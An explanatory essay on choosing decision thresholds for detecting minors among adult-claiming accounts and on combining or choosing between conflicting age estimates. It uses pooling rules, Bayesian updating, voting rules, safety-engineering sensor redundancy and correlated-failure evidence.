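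Tuning is harder to spot. Engineers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, often on accuracy. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows that choosing by accuracy treats the two errors as equally serious. A company that keeps whichever version earns the most in a trial will tend to select one that misses minors, even if it didn't use revenue to train any of them.

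Mentioning the stakes can change a language model's probability estimate. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. They then gave the models the same evidence and the costs of each error, and asked for a probability and a decision. When the models answered without written reasoning, their probabilities moved by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation explains. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had just given. Training the models to keep their original estimates cut the excess shift to 2 to 12 points.

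In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) told models that a missed case was 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm, then compared the thresholds the models acted on with the ones these ratios imply. Of the three models whose thresholds they plot, the most capable, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the implied thresholds. The weaker models' thresholds shifted when the researchers presented the same choice as a bet. A company can avoid both inaccurate and shifting thresholds by asking the model only for a probability, without mentioning what depends on it, and having ordinary code compare that probability with the threshold.

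A company can fairly say that restricting an adult by mistake loses it money, and that this money helps pay for the service. Counting the revenue lost by restricting minors is much harder to defend. If every restricted account costs the company R, whatever the user's age, the threshold becomes (F + R) / (F + M). With F = 1, M = 9 and R = 1, it rises from 10% to 20%. With R = 9 it reaches 100%, and under this formula the company should never protect anyone it isn't certain about. Where the protection exists to stop the company earning money from minors in a certain way, losing that money is the purpose of the rule and shouldn't count against it. At most, F can include the revenue lost on adults.

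### Who bears the costs?

Birnbaum (1977) recalls the standard textbook case of a lamp manufacturer that tests a sample to decide whether to sell the whole batch. The manufacturer loses money if it scraps good lamps and loses customers if it sells bad ones, so it has every reason to estimate both losses honestly. When a system estimates age, the company chooses the ratio between F and M, but the adult mistaken for a child bears most of F, and the child mistaken for an adult bears M.

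Some people will also object that a ratio of nine treats the annoyance of nine adults as equal to the harm to one child. The usual reply, which is correct, is that every threshold implies some ratio. A company that acts only above 50% treats the two errors as equally bad, and one that waits for 70% treats a missed child as less than half as bad as an inconvenienced adult. But this doesn't justify letting the company choose the ratio. A regulator could set it, or a company could publish its own and defend it.

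How much an error matters also varies from person to person. Missing an eleven-year-old is usually worse than missing someone who turns 18 next week, so M is an average over very different cases. False alarms can also harm children, as when a service wrongly concludes that a fourteen-year-old is under 13 and closes the account. Ma and colleagues argue that a wrongly refused child loses a right, not just a convenience. They also found that none of the publications they reviewed reports how often a system is wrong about a fifteen-year-old, and that this research rarely identifies who is responsible when a service wrongly excludes a child. A company that is never held responsible for false alarms will probably set F too low, unless they also reduce its revenue.

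Disputes about the exact ratio often don't change the decision. If one expert thinks a missed case is 5 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 20 times as bad, their thresholds are about 17% and 5%, and the example account is above both. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donor kidneys, uses the same threshold formula and reports results for seven cost ratios between 0.1 and 9, so readers who disagree about the right ratio can see how much it affects the results.

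When the threshold for protection is near the base rate, however, a small change in the weight given to missed cases can reverse the decision. Among 1,000 accounts with a stated adult age, 100 belong to minors. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, protecting all 1,000 accounts (900 false alarms) is as bad as protecting none (100 missed cases). With no other evidence, a service should treat all the account holders as minors if the ratio is ten and none of them if it is eight. The only good way to avoid this sensitivity is to get better evidence about individual accounts.

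The formula also depends on well-calibrated probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models that can either act automatically or ask for a human review, counting a wrong action as ten times as bad as a review. For a calibrated model, the formula's threshold gave an average loss of 0.248 per item, close to the 0.234 from a threshold the researchers fitted to minimise loss on the calibration half of their data. For a poorly calibrated model, the formula's threshold gave a loss of 0.99, which fell to 0.79 after the researchers corrected the probabilities. Poor calibration is a bigger problem when one error is far worse than the other. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the service must tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, and it will have few confirmed minors among its low-scoring accounts to learn from.

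### Rules that don't need a cost ratio

Someone who doesn't trust anyone's cost ratio can limit the errors directly. Suppose a calibrated model sorts the 1,000 accounts into three groups:

| Estimated chance of a minor | Accounts | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| About 1.3% | 750 | 10 | 740 |

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, distinguished two kinds of error and compared them to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. They wrote that which error is worse depends on things like the punishment and the danger to the community, and that mathematics can't settle it. Their method caps the rate of one error and makes the other as rare as that cap allows.

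If the service may miss at most 10% of minors, it should protect the first two groups, which misses 10 minors and restricts 160 adults, the same result as with M = 9F. If the cap is 5%, it must also protect half of the third group, chosen at random because the model can't distinguish between its members. That catches 5 more minors and restricts 370 more adults, or 74 adults for each extra minor. A regulator who picks 5% because it is a round number can impose this ratio even if they would never say that one missed minor is as bad as 74 false alarms.

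Caps are much easier to enforce than cost rules. An inspector with a sample of confirmed ages can check whether a company misses more than 10% of minors, but cannot check whether the company chose its private cost ratio sincerely. The 2026 judgment against Meta uses goals of this kind. A cap also works when nobody knows the base rate, although this becomes a weakness if the base rate changes. Suppose minors fall from 10% of accounts to 1%, and the model still separates minors from adults equally well. To stay under the 10% cap, the service must now restrict about 176 adults for every 9 minors it protects. The cost rule would protect only the first group, where the chance that an account belongs to a minor would have dropped from 60% to about 12%. A cap is therefore better as an outside test of the whole system than as the rule for each account.

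A service can cap both errors if it may leave some accounts undecided. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) develops a method for this and shows that more cases stay undecided when the caps must be verified on limited data. In the example, the service could protect the 60% group, leave the 1.3% group alone and ask the 150 people in the middle for proof of age. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which staff review an application if the face looks younger or older than the declared age by more than a set margin. One version of the margin keeps false acceptances, such as minors accepted as adults, at or below 1%. But the researchers chose that margin and measured the errors on the same images, so the rate could be higher on new applicants.

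Minimax rules, which Wald's theory also covers, minimise the worst expected loss. For a single account with no evidence, minimax means always protecting, because protecting risks a loss of at most 1 and not protecting risks a loss of up to 9. For the policy as a whole, it means making the expected loss for a minor equal to the expected loss for an adult. In the example, the service would protect the first two groups and about 42% of the third, restricting about 310 more adults to catch 4 more minors. That is a sensible safeguard if the share of minors could be anything, but here the company knows it is about 10%. A minimax rule does not use that figure, and it still requires values for F and M.

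Precautionary rules add protection when an estimate is very uncertain. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which deals with alerts about possible cyberattacks, uses the same threshold formula but also escalates very uncertain alerts that score slightly below the threshold. For age, this might mean acting on an 8% chance that a user is underage when the threshold is 10%. If M already reflects how bad a missed case is, restricting the account at 8% counts that harm twice. Asking for proof of age can still make sense if the account is nearly empty, because a little more evidence could easily move the estimate above 10%. An 8% estimate based on ten years of posts is unlikely to change much.

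## Should conflicting estimates be combined, or should one be chosen?

When a threshold falls between two estimates, a company needs a single figure to compare with the threshold. It can combine the estimates or choose one. Statisticians have long studied ways to combine estimates, usually those of human experts, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the early proposals. For the example account, the protective model gives a 60% chance that the user is a minor, the advertising model gives 20%, and the base rate is 10%. The main formulas give results from 38% to 77%, and each result is correct under some assumption about where the two estimates came from.

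### Averaging the estimates

The simplest formula, the linear pool, averages the estimates, so 60% and 20% give 40%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is correct when the two numbers describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. Suppose a family shares a television account, and one model gives a 60% chance that the evening viewer is a minor while another gives 20% for the daytime viewer. If half the viewing happens at each time, the chance that the viewer at an unknown time is a minor is 40%. Averaging also makes sense if exactly one of two models works and nobody has any idea which.

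The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 60% means odds of 1.5 and 20% means odds of 0.25. Averaging the logarithms of these two odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root, which gives about 0.61, or a probability of 38%. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) argues that this method suits people who have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it.

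*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that each pool fails a consistency test that the other passes. One test is whether the order of steps matters. Suppose the user mentions a maths teacher, which minors do three times as often as adults. If the company updates both models' estimates and then averages them, it gets a 62% probability that the user is a minor. If it averages first and then updates, it gets 67%. The logarithmic pool gives 65% either way. Dietrich and List point out that when the order matters, someone can manipulate the result by choosing when to disclose information.

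The other test is whether the combined estimate depends on how the company groups ages. Suppose the protective model's 60% consists of 50% for "under 13" and 10% for "13 to 17", while the advertising model's 20% consists of 2% and 18% for the same groups. A logarithmic pool over three groups (under 13, 13 to 17 and adult) puts the chance of a minor at 29%, compared with 38% over two groups (minor and adult). The linear pool gives 40% in both cases.

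No formula that mixes the sources passes both tests. Following only one source, which Dietrich and List call an "expert rule", passes both because nothing is mixed. Genest and Zidek objected to judging pooling formulas by such tests, because a pooled figure is nobody's personal belief and need not follow the same rules. That is a fair point about a committee's compromise, but a company acts on the pooled figure as if it were a single decision-maker's estimate.

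### Adding up the evidence

When there are only two possible answers, neither pool can produce a figure outside the range of the estimates. Bayesian updating can, because it accounts for how much each estimate adds to what the company already knew. The calculation below assumes that both models are calibrated, start from the 10% base rate and use independent evidence. Independence here means that among minors, and separately among adults, knowing one model's score doesn't help predict the other's.

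- The base rate of 10% means odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 1/9.
- The protective model's odds are 1.5, which is 13.5 times the base odds. Its evidence is therefore 13.5 times as likely for a minor as for an adult.
- The advertising model's odds are 0.25, which is 2.25 times the base odds.
- The combined odds are 1/9 × 13.5 × 2.25 = 3.375, and the probability is 3.375 / 4.375, or about 77%.

The combined estimate is higher than either individual estimate because each is evidence that the user is a minor. Even the advertising model's 20% is twice the base rate.

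Counting accounts gives the same result. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 accounts belong to minors. The protective model scores 540 of the minors and 360 of the adults at 60%, and the advertising model scores 45% of all minors and 20% of all adults at 20%. Both scores are then calibrated. If the models are independent within each age group, 243 of the 540 minors and 72 of the 360 adults also get 20% from the advertising model. Of these 315 accounts with both scores, 77% belong to minors. Averaging the scores gives 40%, which would predict 126 minors in this group, about half the true number.

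The methods are easier to compare in log odds. The base rate contributes −2.20, the protective model adds 2.60 and the advertising model adds 0.81, for a total of 1.22, or a probability of 77%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes the logarithmic pool as averaging the experts' evidence. Here the average of 2.60 and 0.81 is 1.71, and adding it to −2.20 gives the 38% found earlier. That estimate is too low if the two models used different evidence.

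The combined estimate depends heavily on the base rate. Multiplying the two models' odds without correcting for it gives 27%, because that counts the rarity of minors twice. If minors held 20% of the accounts rather than 10%, the advertising model's 20% would be no evidence either way, and the combined estimate would be 60%. If they held 30%, the model's 20% would be evidence of an adult, and the combined estimate would be 47%.

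Some statisticians still prefer the average. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, defend this average, called the linear pool, because it preserves a consensus about the evidence, which they say other rules do not. In the example, both models have evidence of a minor, and the average of 40% preserves that consensus because it is above the base rate. But it is below the protective model's 60%, so adding a second piece of evidence of a minor has made a minor seem less likely.

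### When the components share data

Real components are rarely independent. Suppose both models use the same piece of evidence, such as the accounts the user follows, and it is s times as likely for a minor as for an adult. Multiplying then counts that evidence twice. If the rest of their evidence is independent, dividing by s corrects this, so the combined odds are 3.375 / s.

| How many times as likely the shared evidence is for a minor | Combined estimate |
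|---|---|
| 1 (nothing relevant shared) | 77% |
| 1.5 | 69% |
| 2.25 (all of the advertising model's evidence) | 60% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 13.5 (all of the protective model's evidence) | 20% |

If the protective model has already used all the advertising model's evidence, the answer is 60%. If the advertising model has used all the protective model's evidence, plus further evidence that the user is an adult, the answer is 20%. The simple average happens to be about right when s is 5.

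Shared evidence that points to an adult has the opposite effect. If both models use a saved payment card, and minors are half as likely as adults to have one, counting the card only once raises the answer to 87%. The false birthday needs no such correction, because the 10% base rate is already specific to accounts that state an adult age.

No fixed adjustment fully corrects for evidence that two estimates share. Tammet and colleagues simulated pairs of reports that each used one shared and one private observation, then searched for the best single weight to apply to both log-odds. Even the best weight gave worse probabilities than a calculation that took account of which evidence was shared, because the right correction varied from case to case.

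A company that can check ages can measure the combined estimate directly instead of relying on a formula. In the earlier audit example, 450 of the 1,000 accounts that one model scored at 60% and the other at 20% belonged to minors, so the right estimate for another such account is 45%. This is a simple case of the supra-Bayesian approach, in which one decision-maker treats everyone's reports as data. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) notes that the approach is well grounded in theory but requires a joint model of all the reports. That is manageable for two components, which have 100 possible combinations if each one's scores are divided into ten bands. Six components would have a million combinations, most of them with no confirmed ages.

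### Weighting labels by reliability

Some components return only a label, such as "minor" or "adult". Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out how to weight such votes when some voters are more reliable than others. A component that is right with probability p gets a weight of

log(p / (1 − p)).

A component that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one that is right 50% of the time gets zero. The 90% component therefore outweighs two 70% components but not three.

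With only two components, a weighted vote always follows the more reliable one. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) use the same weights to combine answers from language models. They show that the weighted vote is more accurate than the best single model if the other models' combined weight exceeds that model's own, which cannot happen when there is only one other model. Combining a single protective label with a single advertising label this way therefore gives the same result as choosing the more reliable label.

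The formula assumes that the voters' errors are independent and that both answers are equally likely beforehand (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013, *Consistency of weighted majority votes*). The second assumption is wrong when only 10% of accounts belong to minors. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes a component makes.

Chair and Varshney fixed both problems in 1986 with a rule for networks of detectors. It starts from the log of the base odds and gives each detector one weight for "yes" and another for "no". *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016), which applies the rule to detecting sepsis in newborns, writes out the weights:

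- for a "yes": log((1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate);
- for a "no": log((1 − false-alarm rate) / miss rate), counted in the other direction.

Suppose that out of 100 minors and 900 adults, the protective component flags 70 minors and 60 adults, and the advertising component flags 20 minors and 9 adults. Both classify about 91% of users correctly, so if their outputs were weighted by accuracy alone, they would nearly cancel out when the components disagree.

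| Component | Effect of a flag on the odds of a minor | Effect of no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Protective | Multiplies by 10.5 | Divides by 3.1 |
| Advertising | Multiplies by 20 | Divides by 1.2 |

If only the protective component flags an account, its flag raises the chance that the user is a minor from 10% to 54%, and the absence of a flag from the advertising component lowers it to 49%. That absence is weak evidence because the advertising component misses 80% of minors. If only the advertising component flags the account, the chance is 42%, over four times the 10% base rate.

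The rule needs a lot of information. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) lists the required inputs as each detector's error rates, the base rate and how serious each of the two types of error is. The original version also assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the rule to correlated errors, but someone then has to estimate the correlations.

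Small samples can also distort the weights. If a component gets all ten of its test cases right, its estimated reliability is 100%, so its Nitzan–Paroush weight is infinite and it outvotes everything else. For scarce data, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a gentler weight, the estimated reliability minus one half. The same component then gets a weight of 0.5, and three components with 70% accuracy, weighted 0.2 each, can together outvote it. However, a component that really is excellent then has less influence than its reliability warrants.

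### Estimates from an interested party

The two models may not be neutral, since the people who build an advertising model may prefer one answer to the other. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a similar problem, in which an adviser knows more than the decision-maker but wants a somewhat different outcome. In equilibrium, the adviser reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

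Suppose a company sets the strictness of its protections, from 0 to 100, to match the chance that the user is a minor. Before hearing from its advertising team, the company considers every chance equally likely. The team knows the chance but would like the setting to be 10 points lower. The most informative report the company can believe is whether the chance is above or below 70%, and it responds with a strictness of 85 or 35. At exactly 70%, the team would want 60, which is 25 points from both settings, so it has nothing to gain by misreporting. If the team claimed to give exact figures, it would understate them all, and the company would know this. If the team wanted the setting at least 25 points lower, the company could learn nothing from its reports.

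The people who choose the software's training labels and decide which outputs to share can scheme like this, though the software itself doesn't. According to the theory, a team that benefits from vagueness would likely use vague categories like "unknown", but a team that never needed anything more precise would likely use them too. The company can avoid most of the problem by taking the raw score and checking it against confirmed ages, since the theory is about claims the listener cannot check.

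According to Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), a decision-maker has reason to interpret advice in light of the expert's bias. If the advertising model's 20% is really a 60% that lopsided training weights have lowered, the company should undo the weighting before combining the estimates. It would then have two estimates of 60%, which combine to 95% if the evidence is independent and stay at 60% if both models used the same evidence.

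A biased source can also be unusually convincing. In *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998), Myers argues, following a model by Calvert, that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser gives a leader information that a neutral adviser's could not. In the age example, the advertising component rarely flags anyone and hardly ever flags an adult, so its flag multiplies the odds that the user is a minor by 20, compared with only 10.5 for the protective component's flag. Rarely flagging adults isn't enough to make a flag informative, because a component that flagged 1% of minors and 1% of adults would flag adults just as rarely, but its flags would provide no evidence of age.

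Safety teams also have interests that can bias their classifiers. If managers blame a safety team for every missed child but never for a restricted adult, the team will tend to build a classifier that flags too many people as minors. The classifier's "adult" label then deserves more weight than its "minor" label, because it goes against the team's interest.

The strongest reason to use an advertising model's estimate is that it may be more accurate. Advertisers pay to reach the right audience, so a company has a commercial reason to give its advertising model more data and engineers than its safety classifier. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. In its model, as the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned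 adviser to keep the better-informed one truthful. The leader replaces the better-informed adviser only when the bias grows further.

However, a model that is accurate enough to make money may still be bad at identifying minors. Advertisers value a model that distinguishes 25-year-olds from 45-year-olds even if it can't distinguish 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, and Google's age bands provide no incentive to make the second distinction. A company also loses money when it discovers that a lucrative account belongs to a minor. It should therefore compare the two models on users with confirmed ages around 18, since overall accuracy would mostly measure how well they sort adults by age.

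Using a commercial estimate to protect users can also discourage people from making one. An advertising team that expects the safety team to act on its age estimates has a reason to stop estimating age, just as Meta's employees had a reason not to ask about under-13s.

### The case for choosing one estimate

Combining estimates generally improves accuracy. *Combining forecasts* (1989), a review of the forecasting literature, concludes that combining can make forecasts substantially more accurate, and that simple methods often do about as well as complicated ones. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adds that elaborate methods often overfit, meaning they fit accidental patterns in the data used to build them, and that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real forecasts. A preference for simplicity therefore supports combining estimates with a simple formula,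 but is only a weak reason to discard an estimate.

Accountability is a better reason for choosing one estimate. If one named component decides, a user who appeals knows what to challenge and one team is responsible for any mistake, whereas teams that contribute to a pooled figure can blame each other. Bayesian updating reduces this problem if the company records what each component contributed. For the example account, the record would list −2.20 from the base rate, +2.60 from the protective model and +0.81 from the advertising model, so an investigator could see which number was wrong.

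Choosing the protective model also makes tampering with the advertising model pointless. If the estimates are combined, anyone who can lower the advertising model's estimate can lower the result, and some formulas are much easier to manipulate than others. In the table, the protective model's estimate stays at 60%.

| Advertising model's estimate | Average | Logarithmic pool | Bayesian updating |
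|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 38% | 77% |
| 2% | 31% | 15% | 22% |
| 0.2% | 30% | 5% | 3% |

Averaging limits how far one very confident model can move the result, but the other two methods let it overrule everything else. That is correct if the confidence is justified, but dangerous if someone has adjusted it. A company can reduce this danger by capping each component's influence. For example, if the advertising model can change the odds by no more than a factor of three, it can't lower the protective model's 60% estimate below 33%.

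There is also a mathematical argument for choosing one source. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) considers someone who knows how reliable each source is but not how their errors are related. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed result is to use the best source and ignore the others.

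The two labelling components show why. If a missed minor is nine times as bad as a false alarm, following the protective component alone gives an error score of 330 for the 1,000 accounts (30 missed minors × 9, plus 60 adults wrongly flagged). If the company instead protects anyone flagged by either component, the score depends on what the advertising component adds. If it flags 20 more minors and no more adults, the score falls to 150. If it flags 9 more adults and no more minors, the score rises to 339. Someone who cares only about the worst case should ignore the advertising component, but this gives up a possible reduction of 180 to avoid a possible increase of 9. Few companies should decide this way, because they can measure how many more minors and adults the advertising component flags.

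The best source can differ from one action to another. De Oliveira and colleagues give the example of two treatments, one for Covid and one for flu. Doctors know how a cough and a fever each relate to the two diseases, but not how the symptoms occur together. Basing both decisions on one symptom guarantees a value of 15, while basing the Covid decision on the cough and the flu decision on the fever guarantees 17. Similarly, a platform could let one component govern advertising and another govern account deletion. If the two errors were equally bad, the advertising component would be slightly better than the protective one, with a loss of 89 against 90.

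This argument assumes the company knows how reliable each source is on its own. If nobody has checked either model, the company can't tell which is better, and Berend and Kontorovich note that no voting rule is best for every possible set of reliabilities. The company can then reasonably use the model whose owners gain less from missing minors, but only until it has checked both. Confirming the ages behind 400 randomly chosen accounts with the same pair of scores would show the share of minors among such accounts to within about 5 percentage points.

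## How do safety engineers decide which sensor to believe?

Chemical plants, railways and aircraft often have several sensors measuring the same thing, because a sensor can break without anyone noticing. When the readings differ, there is rarely time to ask a person which is right, so engineers choose a rule in advance for resolving the disagreement. They also calculate how often each rule will fail.

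### Voting rules

Suppose a tank has two pressure sensors, and high pressure should shut the plant down. Under a "one out of two" rule, which engineers write as 1oo2, a high reading from either sensor shuts the plant down. Under 2oo2, both readings must be high. With three sensors, a common choice is 2oo3, where any two high readings are enough. A single sensor is 1oo1.

According to a textbook chapter from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, a k-out-of-n group works as long as at least k of its n sensors do, so it can lose n − k of them. It takes k simultaneous false alarms to stop the plant. The 1oo2 rule therefore tolerates a dead sensor but not a false alarm, and 2oo2 does the reverse. The 2oo3 rule tolerates one of either but needs a third sensor.

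For two estimates, the most-protective-wins rule is the same as 1oo2. In the example account, one model gives a 60% chance that the user is a minor and the other gives 20%. 1oo2 compares the higher figure with the threshold, while 2oo2 compares the lower one, so at a 50% threshold only 1oo2 protects the user.

When three sensors return numbers, engineers can also use *mid-value selection*, which takes the middle reading. If three models put a user's age at 15, 16 and 34, the middle value is 16, while the average is about 22. One wildly wrong reading cannot move the middle value outside the range of the other two. The middle reading is above a limit exactly when at least two of the three are, so mid-value selection leads to the same decision as 2oo3. The method does not work with only two estimates.

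### How often each rule fails

A safety function fails on demand if it does nothing when the danger arrives. If a sensor breaks silently λ times a year on average and technicians test it every T years, a broken sensor goes unnoticed for about half the interval between tests. The probability P that it is broken when needed is therefore roughly λT/2. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) lists approximations for the other rules. They use β, the fraction of these silent failures that have a common cause, such as a technician who miscalibrates every sensor in the same way.

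| Rule | Probability of failure on demand | If P = 1%, β = 0 | If P = 1%, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | P | 1% | 1% |
| 2oo2 | 2P | 2% | about 2% |
| 1oo2 | (4/3)P² + βP | 0.013% | 0.11% |
| 2oo3 | 4P² + βP | 0.04% | 0.14% |

A sensor that fails silently once every 25 years on average, and is tested every six months, has a 1% chance of failing on demand. Adding a second sensor under 1oo2 voting, where either sensor can trigger the safety response, makes failure on demand 75 times rarer if all sensor failures are independent. If a tenth of them are shared, failure on demand becomes only about nine times rarer, and shared failures cause about 90% of the remaining cases.

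Multiplying the two sensors' chances of being broken would give P², without the 4/3. The extra third arises because both sensors are most likely to be broken just before a test and least likely just after one, so even unrelated breakdowns tend to coincide. For 2oo3, the factor is 4 because there are three pairs of sensors that could fail together.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives fuller formulas from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. These also include repair time and failures that the equipment's own diagnostics detect. For 1oo2 and 2oo3, they still add a term for shared failures to a term for independent ones.

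The rules rank in the opposite order for needless shutdowns. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm once in ten years, and technicians repair the fault within a day. Under 1oo2 the plant stops needlessly once every five years, twice as often as with one sensor. Under 2oo2 or 2oo3, it stops needlessly only if a second sensor raises a false alarm before the first is repaired. If the sensors fail independently, that happens about once in 18,000 years under 2oo2 and once in 6,000 years under 2oo3. But if a tenth of the false alarms have a shared cause, the plant stops needlessly about once a century under either rule.

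### A million accounts

The same arithmetic applies to age detectors. Suppose one million accounts claim to be adult, but minors hold 100,000 of them. Each detector misses 20% of the minors and flags 5% of the adults. For now, assume the detectors' errors are independent within each age group.

| Rule | Minors missed | Adults flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 20,000 | 45,000 |
| Either of two flags (1oo2) | 4,000 | 87,750 |
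| Both of two must flag (2oo2) | 36,000 | 2,250 |
| Two of three must flag (2oo3) | 10,400 | 6,525 |

The two-out-of-three rule misses fewer minors and wrongly flags fewer adults than a single detector. If a missed minor is nine times as bad as a wrongly flagged adult, it is also better than the either-flags rule, with a total loss of about 100,000 compared with 124,000. Either-flags becomes the better rule only once a missed minor is about 13 times as bad.

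The company needs to run the third detector only on accounts where the first two disagree, because its result doesn't matter elsewhere. There are 117,500 such accounts, and 32,000 of them belong to minors. The company could instead ask those users for proof of age. If the proof were perfect, the only remaining errors would be the 4,000 minors and 2,250 adults whom both detectors misclassified.

The rules that combine detectors miss a different number of minors if the detectors' errors aren't independent. Suppose half of each detector's misses come from a shared cause, such as 10% of the minors having accounts too new to give any model behaviour to work with. Either-flags then misses about 11,100 minors instead of 4,000: the 10,000 whom no detector can find and about 1,100 whom both miss by coincidence. Two out of three misses about 13,100. Both-must-flag improves, from 36,000 to 28,900, because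 overlapping misses affect fewer people.

Adding detectors can't solve this. If the company used ten and flagged a user whenever any one of them did, it would still miss 10,000 minors, and it would flag about 361,000 adults if the false alarms were independent. Asking for proof of age when detectors disagree wouldn't help the missed minors either, because none of the detectors flags them.

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four levels, which the risk engineer Iddir describes as order-of-magnitude bands of risk reduction. The lowest level requires a function to fail on fewer than 10% of demands. The either-flags rule would meet that requirement if errors were independent, since it would miss 4% of minors, but it fails with the shared cause because it misses 11%.

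### Do separate detectors fail separately?

Programmers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate people would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, a system runs several such versions and uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

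Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. They actually did so in 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

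The programs shared faults because some parts of the problem were harder for everyone. Copying doesn't explain it, since the first shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities. One hard part was that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of those cases. Age detectors probably have hard cases in common too. A browsing model, a chat model and a selfie check may all classify a seventeen-year-old with a full-time job and an adult face as an adult.

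Knight and Leveson noted that their result might not extend to other programs. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Some of the method's proponents criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

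Independence is hard to test in aviation because life-critical software must fail extremely rarely. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Age detectors fail often enough to make the test easy. Given 500 confirmed minors, each detector in the example would miss about 100. About 20 minors would be missed by both if the detectors' errors were independent, and about 56 if half of the misses had a shared cause. A company that advertises "layers" of age detection could publish how many minors all its layers miss in such a test.

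N-version programming has become popular again because language models write programs cheaply, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

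Majority voting can do worse than using one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one.

None of this research measured age or safety classifiers. Agreement on a wrong answer means less when there are only two possible answers, because two models that both misclassify a minor must both have answered "adult". It is more useful to know how often the models are wrong about the same person.

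*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If two age detectors' misses had a correlation of 0.77, either-flags would miss about 16,300 of the 100,000 minors, not much better than the 20,000 that one detector misses. With a correlation in the human range, it would miss between 5,600 and 8,800. Forecasting errors may not be a good guide to age detection, but a company that adds a second language model as a check shouldn't assume that the pair will miss only 4,000.

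### Two sensors that froze together

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in France, killing all seven people aboard. The airline XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased aircraft to its owner, and this flight, 888T, was a check of its systems before the handover, according to BEA's *Information Sheet I*. (The BEA is France's air accident investigator.)

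The A320 has three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers keep pilots from exceeding a safe angle. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces the BEA's findings on how these sensors failed on one flight. Three days before that flight, workers rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water entered sensors 1 and 2, froze at cruising altitude and left them stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These readings were normal for cruise and almost identical, so the monitoring system gave no warning.

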